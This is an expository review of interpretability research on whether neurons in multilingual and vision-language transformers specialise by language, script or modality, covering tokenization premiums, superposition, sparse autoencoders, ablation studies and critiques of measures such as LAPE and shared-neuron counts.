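# Language, Script and Modality in the Neurons of Multilingual and Vision-Language Models

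## What a neuron is and how languages and images reach it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are trained on text in many languages and use the same weights for Hindi, Chinese and English. Vision-language models also process images with those weights. Nobody assigns parts of the network to particular languages or to images during training, so researchers have to check afterwards whether such parts have formed. They often study individual neurons, small components that they can record, switch off or amplify one at a time, to find out whether each is used for one language, writing system or kind of input, or for several.

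### Neurons in a feed-forward block

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which stack a few dozen layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention, the first part of a layer, moves information between positions. The feed-forward block (or MLP) then processes each position separately, expanding the vector into a longer hidden vector and compressing that back to the original width. A neuron is one element of the hidden vector.

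In older models a neuron takes one dot product between its input weights and the vector x at that position, and applies a curve such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Current models mostly use a gated linear unit (GLU), in variants that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the formula out for a single neuron. With g for the gate weights and u for the linear input weights, the activation is

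a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative z. The block multiplies a by a third weight vector, the neuron's output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. For a whole layer at once the formula reads FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃)W₂, with ⊗ for multiplication element by element. Llama models use Swish, and Gemma models use a similar curve called GELU. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

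A gated activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so "active" needs a definition. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate factor, Swish(g · x), exceeds zero. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, the gate factor is 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3. The neuron counts as active, and it subtracts about 5.3 times its output weights from the stream. If g · x is −0.5 and u · x is −4, the gate factor is −0.19 and the activation is about +0.76. The neuron then counts as inactive, although it still changes the stream. The rule also ignores the size of a positive gate factor, so 0.01 counts as much as 10.

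Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, use a stricter threshold. They rescale each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10 and call an image token highly activated above 2 and a text token highly activated above 3. Because studies define "active" so differently, their percentages of active neurons are not directly comparable.

### From text to tokens

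Text enters the network as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, that goes into the first layer. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a training corpus. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, run BPE on the string "she_shakes_shoes". It first merges "s" and "h" into "sh", then "_" and "sh" into "_sh", then "e" and "s" into "es". These three merges reduce the string from sixteen characters to nine tokens.

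English dominates the usual corpora, so common English words soon become single tokens, while Hindi words often stay in fragments. Encoding adds to the gap. Sharma (2026) points out in *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* that a Devanagari character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding, whereas an unaccented Latin letter takes one. A tokenizer that starts from bytes therefore needs two merges to form a single Hindi character.

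Churchill and Skiena measure the result as a tokenization premium, the average ratio of a sentence's token count in a given language to that of its English counterpart. On professionally translated sentences, the Hindi premium is 4.83 with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2.56 with that of Llama 3 and 1.59 with that of GPT-4o. Sharma's ratios imply about 1.31 for Gemma 3. The premium therefore depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary, and newer vocabularies have reduced it considerably.

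Script is only part of the explanation. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, compared translations of Python tutoring texts and found a premium of 1.72 for Hindi under GPT-4o's tokenizer but 2.37 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters. They suspect its tone marks and underdots, which vocabularies cover badly. (The Yoruba texts were machine translations, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

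The way a tokenizer splits text affects what a neuron can respond to. A neuron in an early layer may detect only a common fragment of Devanagari, but if Hindi is the only language in a test that uses the script, it will look like a neuron for Hindi. The fragments also differ between models. According to *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Llama 2's tokenizer represents Devanagari characters as single tokens, while Llama 3's splits them into byte-level pieces.

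### From images to visual tokens

A vision-language assistant takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder, itself usually a transformer, cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A connector converts these vectors to the width of the language model's embeddings. In LLaVA, an early and much-studied assistant, the connector is a single trainable matrix (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Gemma 3 pools an image's 4,096 patches and then projects them, which gives 256 visual tokens (Gu, Sie and colleagues, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen 2.5 VL uses a small MLP, and the resulting patch vectors sit in the context like any other token embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

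From that point on, the feed-forward blocks that process words also process the image, but visual tokens still differ from text tokens. A visual token is a vector computed afresh for each image and has no entry in the vocabulary. The model never has to produce visual tokens, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual practice of leaving them out of the training loss, so images shape the neurons only through the text that the model must predict. Gu and colleagues note that in Gemma 3, the tokens of an image can attend to one another but not to a question that comes after the image, so a neuron's activations on the image are the same whatever the user asks afterwards.

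In an example from Xu and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5 receives a photograph of a pile of pink frosted doughnuts. One neuron is highly active both on the image patches that show the doughnuts and on the tokens that spell "doughnuts" in the text about the picture.

### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated triggers and are usually called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

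The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature an overlapping combination of neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are equally spaced in the plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the first feature. If the first two features are present together, each gives only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. The first neuron, taken by itself, changes its value for all three features, so it appears to have no single meaning.

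Languages seem well suited to this arrangement, since few texts contain both Hindi and Vietnamese. A neuron could help represent a Hindi feature and an unrelated Vietnamese one with little interference, and a test that measures only which languages activate it would list it as a neuron for both.

It is less clear how widely this explanation applies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied very small networks. They expect the basic phenomenon to occur in real models too, but are much less sure that the detailed geometry will carry over. They also observe that neurons in the first feed-forward block of language models are often extremely polysemantic. A shortage of neurons cannot be the only cause of polysemanticity. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise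 from random initialization even when neurons outnumber features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the underlying features. It is a separate small network that researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the model, and it approximates each vector h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, called an SAE feature, each f is its strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. One common design keeps only the K largest. In the toy case above, a successful SAE would find the three directions from pairs of neuron values alone. The SAE does not change the language model. It describes the same activations in a second way, with some reconstruction error, and one feature typically involves many neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic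 Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "unit" for either a neuron or an SAE feature, which is convenient when a statement covers both.

### Switching units off and measuring the damage

Recording activations cannot show what a unit contributes, so researchers change the activation and measure the effect. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so the unit adds nothing to the stream. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of texts, which removes only the part of its contribution that varies with the input. The choice can matter a lot. If a neuron averages 3.0 over all texts and 3.2 on Hindi, mean ablation shifts its activation on Hindi text by an average of 0.2, while zero ablation shifts it by 3.2 and may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. A large effect from zeroing such a neuron is therefore weak evidence that it plays a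 role specific to Hindi.

In steering, the researcher uses the same access to set chosen activations to high values, or to add a vector to the stream, while the model is writing. The researcher then checks whether the output changes, for example from English to Chinese.

The standard measure of damage is the average negative log-probability (NLL) of the correct next token. For a text of N tokens it is

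NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has an NLL of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Higher values of both are worse. Sharma warns that perplexity is not comparable across tokenizers with different vocabularies. Comparisons between languages within one model also need care, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. With a Hindi premium of 2.56, a sentence of 25 tokens in English takes 64 in Hindi, so a rise of 0.1 in NLL per token adds 2.5 to the English total and 6.4 to the Hindi total.

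A damage matrix collects such results. Each row is a set of ablated neurons, each column a language tested, and each cell the loss in performance. The numbers here are invented and give the rise in NLL:

| Neurons ablated | Chinese text | Japanese text | Hindi text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese set | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Japanese set | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Hindi set | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Random set of equal size | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

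In the top row, NLL without the Chinese set rises by 0.90 on Chinese, 0.40 on Japanese and 0.05 on Hindi. The rise on Chinese multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The rise on Hindi is close to what removing random neurons causes, so the Chinese set does not matter for Hindi in particular. The damage to Japanese is real, but individual neurons in the set may be important for both languages, or the set may contain some neurons important for Chinese and others important for Japanese. The row can't distinguish between these explanations because it only shows the effect of removing the whole set. Tang and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Llama 2, with the large values mostly on the diagonal and visible cross-damage between Chinese and Japanese.

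They also report that about 25 percent of the neurons for these two languages coincide. Other studies report the Jaccard overlap, which is easy to confuse with this percentage. It is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. If two sets of 100 neurons share 25, the Jaccard overlap is 25/175, or about 0.14. A Jaccard overlap of 0.3 means that two sets of equal size share about 46 percent of their neurons.

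### Three meanings of mixing

When a paper reports that a neuron mixes languages, it may mean that the neuron is active on text in several languages. Counting activations in each language is enough to establish this, but not whether the neuron does anything useful for those languages, since other neurons may supply the same information.

A stronger claim is that the model's processing of several languages depends on the neuron. Only an intervention can support this, ideally one that changes that neuron alone and is compared with a random baseline. Verma and colleagues similarly distinguish information that is accessible in a network from units that its output depends on.

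The claim may instead be about content. The doughnut neuron appears to carry one meaning in two modalities, and a neuron could likewise carry one meaning in Hindi, Chinese and English. But a polysemantic neuron might be active in the same three languages because it responds to a Hindi verb ending, a Chinese surname and English dates. The two neurons could have identical activation counts for each language, so telling them apart requires looking at the inputs that activate them most or decomposing the activations with an SAE.

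### Four views

One view is that each language has its own neurons, and that a model's command of a language rests largely on a small set of them in its first and last layers. Tang and colleagues defend this view with a score called LAPE, which is low for neurons active mainly in one or two languages. A second view is that neurons are mostly shared, so most of the network serves all or most languages and only a small remainder belongs to any one of them. The script view, which Verma and colleagues support, is that neurons that look specific to a language respond mainly to its writing system and its tokens. The feature view is that individual neurons blend too many things to be worth sorting by language, and that SAE features are the better unit.

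## The view that each language has its own neurons

A neuron dedicated to detecting French would be useful to a language model, because almost every prediction on a page of French depends on the language, which stays the same for thousands of tokens whatever the topic. Superposition, in which features share neurons, works well for features that seldom occur together, but a feature present on every token of a document would interfere with any other feature that used the same neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that avoiding this interference could justify dedicating a whole neuron to one feature, and they looked for neurons that identify the language of a text.

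### One neuron for French

In "Finding Neurons in a Haystack," Gurnee et al. studied seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using multilingual text from European Parliament proceedings. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in a sequence, then trained classifiers to recognize French from a single neuron's average. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could look like a general French neuron when averaged, so they also recorded the best candidates' activations on each token. The neuron they describe in detail was active on French tokens generally and nearly inactive on other tokens.

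Many tokens occur in more than one language, and such a neuron may help the model tell which language it is reading. The same study describes a neuron for the programming language Go that is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other code.

Gurnee and colleagues next set the French neuron to zero on every token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French sequences rose by 8 percent on average, while the loss on other text hardly rose. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the French loss by only 0.2 percent. They think that larger models sometimes replace one neuron for a broad feature with several for narrower ones. If this happened to French, researchers have to look for sets of neurons in large models.

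They call the French neuron apparently monosemantic (responsive to one feature only) but say that this is extremely hard to prove. The neuron is also active on French names in non-French text. It could have some rare, unrelated trigger too, and ruling that out would require searching billions of tokens.

### LAPE step by step

Training a separate classifier for each language and neuron is slow in a model with millions of neurons. LAPE, the score that Tang and colleagues proposed, needs only counts. They run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model. For each neuron and each language k they record the activation probability pₖ, the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's gate factor exceeds zero. They then divide each probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results p′ₖ sum to one, and compute the entropy

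LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ × ln p′ₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of French tokens, 3 percent of Chinese tokens and 3 percent of Vietnamese tokens. These probabilities add up to 0.66, and dividing each by 0.66 gives 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The French term contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the other two contribute 0.14 each, for a LAPE of 0.37 nats. A neuron equally active in all three languages has the maximum LAPE, ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

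Tang and colleagues keep the neurons in the lowest 1 percent of scores. The score alone would include neurons that are hardly ever active, because probabilities of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0003 have the same proportions as those in the example and so also give 0.37. They therefore also require an activation probability above the 95th percentile of all measured probabilities, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes that threshold. The threshold is high enough to exclude a neuron that detects one common French word, since it would not be active on half of all French tokens.

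The rules allow a neuron to belong to more than one language. A neuron with activation probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.03 for three languages has a LAPE of 0.79. If that is low enough to fall in the bottom 1 percent, the neuron joins the sets of the first two languages. The outcome also depends on which languages are tested. This comparison left out Portuguese, so a neuron for both Spanish and Portuguese would look like a neuron for Spanish alone.

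### The neurons in Llama 2 and BLOOM

Tang and colleagues compared English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. Their main models were Llama 2, in three sizes, and the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, which they did not test on Japanese because its training data included none. These models are now old, dating from 2022 and 2023, but in most later work on language neurons, researchers either build on the study or dispute it.

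They set the neurons selected for each language to zero, one language at a time, and measured how much perplexity rose in every language. The test used a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all written after September 2022 so that the models could not have trained on it. The large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been removed. They then tried other ways of choosing neurons in Llama 2. When they computed the same entropy from average activation values instead of probabilities, removing the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. Taking every neuron that is active on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens gave no clear pattern, and neither did choosing the weights that changed in a particular way when they fine-tuned the model on one language. The original pattern therefore doesn't result from every selection method. It also appeared in OPT, Mistral and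 Phi-2.

Deactivating one language's neurons also affected related languages. When Tang and colleagues deactivated increasingly large French sets, up to 10 percent of all neurons, perplexity rose steeply on French, noticeably on Spanish and much less on the other languages. In the largest Llama 2, deactivating the Spanish set harmed French answers almost as much as deactivating the French set. GPT-4's grades for those answers fell from 4.19 to 2.57 on a ten-point scale without the Spanish set, and to 2.50 without the French set. Tang and colleagues attribute the overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons to shared characters, which are a feature of script as much as of language.

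Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2. This total follows from their selection rule, which picks 1 percent of the model's 2.29 million neurons and would have picked about as many from any network of that size. The division among languages is more informative. The table gives each language's number of neurons and its share of the training text. For BLOOM, the neuron numbers are sums of the layer-by-layer counts that Tang and colleagues published.

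| Language | Neurons, Llama 2 70B | Share of training text | Neurons, BLOOM 7.1B | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 89.70% | 445 | 33.68% |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 0.13% | 653 | 18.13% |
| French | 6,082 | 0.16% | 680 | 14.46% |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 0.13% | 918 | 12.16% |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 0.08% | 551 | 3.04% |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 0.03% | 2,823 | 1.39% |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 0.10% | not tested | 0.00% |

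English has the fewest neurons of its own in both models, although it has the most training text. Tang and colleagues suspect that a dominant language needs fewer such neurons, and they find that sentence vectors from other languages in Llama 2 line up best after a shift towards English. This would fit with a model that processes other languages partly through neurons it developed for English. Those neurons would be active in every language and have a high LAPE, so the figure of 836 counts only the neurons that English uses and most other languages don't, rather than all the neurons English depends on. The counts don't simply depend on the amount of training text, since Vietnamese has few neurons in BLOOM despite its small share of the text.

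The seven Llama 2 figures add up to 34,527, an average of 1.5 languages per selected neuron. If no neuron belonged to more than two languages, about half of them would belong to two. "Language-specific" in this study therefore often means specific to a small group of languages. The average for the 7-billion-parameter model is about 1.4, so the counts don't support Tang and colleagues' statement that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in a single language.

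### First and last layers

The argument depends partly on which layers contain these neurons. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the second layer accounts for about 6,900 of the 34,527 assignments. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, the numbers climb after that, and each of the last four layers has over 1,000. Tang and colleagues compared these counts with how similar the model's vectors are for translations of the same text. The similarity rises quickly in the early layers, peaks and then falls, roughly the inverse of the neuron counts. They propose that the bottom layers use language-specific neurons to convert each language into a common representation, the middle layers work with that representation, and the top layers use language-specific neurons again to convert it back into the words of one language.

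The counts for BLOOM fit only half of this account. The first 15 of its 30 layers together have 27 assignments, while the last layer has 1,837. BLOOM also has to convert its input somehow, so either it does so with neurons that several languages use, or LAPE misses the neurons involved. Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons, including the French one, mostly in middle layers. They studied a different family of models, Pythia, and used a different test, a classifier, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat the concentration at both ends as a general law.

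### Neurons as language classifiers

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They studied three sizes of XGLM, three of BLOOM and two of Llama 2, using 500 short texts in each of English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For every neuron, they averaged the output over the tokens of each text and used that average to predict whether the text was in a given language, such as German.

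They score the guesses by average precision. They rank all the texts by the neuron's output, from highest to lowest. For each German text, they calculate what fraction of the texts from the top of the ranking through that one are German, and then they average these fractions. For example, if there are six texts and the only German ones rank first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that detects German perfectly scores 1, and one with no relation to German scores about 0.17, since a sixth of the texts in the full set are German.

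For each language, the method selects the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. In the case of German, a very low score means that the neuron's output is smallest on German, which identifies the language just as well as a high score. LAPE misses such neurons, because one that is active in every language except German would have a fairly high entropy and, even if it passed the entropy threshold, would not count towards German.

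Kojima and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than Tang and colleagues do. They count 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger total equals the number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in every layer, including the four attention matrices. The two studies therefore rank different populations, and their sets of language-specific neurons can't be matched one for one.

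In their histograms, the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons lie mostly in the first and last few layers, and those with middling scores lie in the middle of the network. They also fitted curves to these distributions. For German, French and Spanish in the smaller Llama 2, the curve for the top 1,000 neurons rises towards the final layers without a second peak at the start, which again suggests that language-specific neurons are concentrated more in the final layers than in the first.

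They report in their abstract that the overlap between languages is under 5 percent. This is right for the smallest XGLM, where the largest overlap, between French and Chinese, is 93 neurons out of 2,000. But in the smallest BLOOM, Spanish and French share 168, or 8.4 percent, according to their appendix. Although these percentages are small, two random sets of 2,000 from that model's 221,184 neurons would share only about 18, so Spanish and French share roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

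Ranking neurons also produces a full list for any language, because the method selects a fixed number. BLOOM's intended training data contain no German or Japanese, yet the method yields 2,000 neurons for each. Kojima and colleagues suggest that some text in those languages may have slipped into the data, but a full list is not evidence that a language has its own neurons. That evidence has to come from interventions, which support the view better. Both teams could make models write in another language by setting such neurons to the values they normally have in that language.

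### School subjects as a control

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, preprint, August 2026) examines whether a search of this kind would find "dedicated" neurons for any way of sorting text, a question these studies did not address. It applies one procedure to two sets of categories. The first set divides English exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second divides text into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), with 939,008 neurons in all.

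Their measure uses the size of activations, while LAPE uses how often neurons activate. For each neuron, they take the average absolute activation in each category and divide it by the sum over the four categories. A neuron with averages of 1.0 on Chinese and 0.2 on each of the others has a Chinese share of 1.0/1.6, or 62.5 percent. A neuron that is equally active in all four categories has a share of 25 percent in each. Beforehand, they set aside the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest activations overall, because removing those harms performance on everything.

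Among the school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons has a share above 60 percent, and 99 percent of them are below 39 percent. For the languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons exceed 60 percent, depending on the model. The models do represent the subject of a question, since a simple classifier that reads many activations at once identifies it more than 85 percent of the time, but they don't have neurons reserved for it. This contrast is probably the best single argument for the view, because it shows that strong selectivity doesn't appear automatically.

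For the damage matrices, Armstrong and colleagues zero the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for a category. They then measure the rise in NLL on each category and subtract the rise from zeroing a random set of the same size.

| Model | Neurons with a share above 60% | Mean of diagonal (nats) | Mean off the diagonal (nats) | Ratio, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 | about 150 |
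| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 | about 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | +0.006 | about 560 |

The diagonal values are very large. A rise of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about six, and the largest single value, 8.58 nats for Chinese in Mistral, multiplies it by more than 5,000. The same Chinese set costs English 0.013 nats. In the matrices for school subjects, which use accuracy instead of NLL, the diagonal mean is at most 2.4 times the mean of the other cells. (The preprint describes these matrices as flat, which is a little generous.)

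### What the ratios and percentages are worth

The preprint's abstract reports diagonal-to-off-diagonal ratios of up to 595 to 1. These ratios are a poor summary because their denominators are close to zero. If Mistral's off-diagonal mean were 0.001 instead of 0.006, its ratio would rise to 3,370, and if the mean were 0.1, the ratio would fall to 34. In all three cases the finding would be the same: the damage to other categories is tiny compared with the diagonal mean of 3.37 nats. In two of the models the off-diagonal mean is negative because the selected neurons harmed the other categories slightly less than random neurons did, and a ratio to a negative number has no sensible interpretation. A mean near zero can also hide positive and negative cells that cancel out. The random baseline adds noise too, since Armstrong and colleagues drew only one random set per experiment. It is safer to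 report the diagonal in nats alongside the largest off-diagonal cell.

The random set is also a limited control because it matches the selected set in number of neurons but not in how much activation it removes. Neurons chosen for their high relative activity on Chinese may well be more active on Chinese text than typical neurons, so zeroing them would move the network further from its usual state on that language. This alone may cause some of the damage on the diagonal, although it could hardly account for 8.58 nats.

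The preprint gives three figures for the share of the damage that comes from removing the top 2 percent of neurons. Its list of contributions gives approximately 94 percent of the maximum across all languages and models, the results section gives an average of 72 percent, and a figure caption gives 91.6 percent for Chinese in Mistral. In that last case, removing 2 percent of neurons does 8.58 nats of damage. This is 95 percent of the 9.03 nats at which the damage levels off once 5 percent are gone, and 91.6 percent of the damage from removing 20 percent. The 94 percent figure therefore looks like the most favourable case, and 72 percent is the better figure for languages in general. The English curves are the shallowest in all three models, which agrees with the small number of English neurons that Tang and colleagues found.

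The claim that the damage grows with model size also depends heavily on one cell, the one for Chinese in Mistral. Without it, Mistral's diagonal mean falls from 3.37 to 1.63. The three models also come from different developers, so size is not the only difference between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the sets barely overlap, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.003. Much of this separation follows from the measure, because a neuron's shares sum to one and a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. Two random sets of this size would overlap more, at about 0.01. The sets for school subjects are almost as separate, with a maximum of 0.016, even though none of their neurons passes the 60 percent threshold. Most neurons in the language sets do not pass it either, since the four sets of 2 percent together cover nearly 8 percent of the network and only about 1 percent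 of neurons have a share above 60 percent. The diagonal damage therefore comes from sets made up largely of neurons with a moderate preference.

In these models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons cluster in the final layers, while those for English and code are spread fairly evenly across layers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning removed the cluster that Tang and colleagues had seen in the first layers. They admit that the comparison is indirect. BLOOM also lacked this cluster, even though it had not been instruction-tuned.

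Armstrong and colleagues explain language neurons as a result of training. Chinese and English text consist of largely different tokens, so over billions of updates the Chinese text adjusts some neurons and mostly leaves alone the ones that English relies on. Questions about cell biology and differential equations share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so their updates fall on the same neurons. If this is right, the separation depends on how much the tokens of two bodies of text differ, and they expect languages that share many tokens with English to have weaker sets of language neurons. Their sample of three languages and code is too small to test that. It also contains no language written in two scripts, which would be needed to separate the effect of the tokens from that of the language.

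## The view that most neurons are shared across languages

In the three models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, only about 1 percent of neurons strongly preferred one language or code. People who think most neurons are shared focus on the rest. They hold that a model handles details specific to each language near its input and output, and does most of its other processing with neurons that serve all or most languages.

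The main reason to expect most neurons to be shared across languages is that sharing is efficient. A model needs the fact that Paris is the capital of France whatever the language of the question, and learning it once takes less capacity than learning it separately for each language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, apply the same reasoning to grammar, where one representation of the plural would take less capacity than one per language. But this only shows that sharing would be useful, and estimates of how much sharing occurs depend heavily on how researchers count shared neurons.

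### Counting the neurons active in every language

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave models the same question in ten languages. They measured each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and counted the neuron as active if the value was above zero. For that question, a neuron is all-shared if it is active in all ten languages, partial-shared if active in two to nine, specific if active in only one, and non-activated if active in none.

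The main model was BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM further trained on instructions. One task was XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On average, 76.7 percent of neurons were non-activated, 10.3 percent partial-shared, 9.9 percent all-shared and 3.1 percent specific. Most neurons are not shared in this sense because most are inactive on any given question. But of the neurons active in at least one language, about 87 percent were active in several.

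The proportions change with the task. When the model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is", more neurons were partial-shared or specific and far fewer were all-shared. Part of the difference may come from the last token. The English template for this task ends in a word, while those for the other tasks end in a question mark or a colon, which many languages also use. Hardly any neuron kept the same class on every question, even within one task.

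Wang and colleagues also report that partial sharing increases when they compare nine languages instead of three. This largely follows from the definitions. A neuron that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays partial-shared however many languages are added, and an all-shared neuron becomes partial-shared if it is inactive in a new language. Adding languages can therefore only enlarge the partial-shared class, even though the model is the same.

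The activity threshold matters just as much. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the English version of a question, 0.4 on the Chinese and 0.1 on the Hindi. With a threshold of zero, all three languages share it; with 0.2, only English and Chinese do; and with 1, it is specific to English. Raising the threshold can only shrink the all-shared class, so 9.9 percent is an upper limit for this model and task, and the share of neurons that are strongly active in every language could be much lower.

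They also conclude that sharing doesn't follow language similarity, since in the upper layers German shares about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. BLOOMZ is a poor model for this comparison because the intended training data for BLOOM contain no German.

### Removing the shared neurons

Wang and colleagues then set each class of neurons to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI again. These are some of their results, in percent:

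| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.85 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Partial-shared | 10.30 | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Specific | 3.12 | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Random | 15 | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |

The all-shared neurons clearly matter most, but the table makes the contrast look larger than it is. The specific set covers ten languages, so if it is divided evenly among them, only about 0.3 percent of the network is specific to English, compared with 9.85 percent in the all-shared set. The random set is also a weak control, because about three quarters of its neurons were already inactive. The partial-shared set is a better comparison, since it is slightly larger than the all-shared set and removing it lowers performance by only about one point.

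The function of the all-shared neurons is less clear. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33 percent. An accuracy of 3.5 percent suggests that the model has mostly stopped giving valid answers, so these neurons may support something as basic as responding in the required format. A neuron could also be active in all ten languages because it is polysemantic, or because it adds nearly the same vector to the stream on every input. To establish a common function, researchers have to connect a neuron to particular content and show that it plays the same role in several languages.

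### The same grammar in different languages

Grammar offers content that languages share, because many of them mark number, gender or tense. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages. It used multilingual BERT (m-BERT) and two sizes of XLM-R, which learn by filling in masked words. A "neuron" in this paper is one of the numbers in the vector that the last layer produces for a word (768 in m-BERT), not an element of a feed-forward block.

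For each language and category, they trained a probe, a classifier that predicts, for example, whether a noun is singular or plural. They trained it on many different subsets of the dimensions so that they could use it to measure how informative any subset is. They then chose 50 dimensions one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the predictions. The training and test data contained different words, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing them.

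On average, two languages share about 20 percent of their top 50 dimensions, or about 10. Two random sets of 50 from m-BERT's 768 dimensions would share about 3, so the overlap is above chance but modest. It may be an underestimate, because if several dimensions carry the same information, the procedure can pick different ones in different languages. The overlap also varies widely between categories. In m-BERT, it is statistically significant in 40 percent of language pairs for number and in none for mood.

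A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) therefore uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of a change in the input passes through a given neuron. It found that languages share neurons for syntactic agreement in autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right.

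Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammar in SAE features instead of neurons. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, and trained classifiers to recognize grammatical concepts in the same layer. For each concept and language, they selected the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. The Jaccard overlap between languages reached 0.5, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

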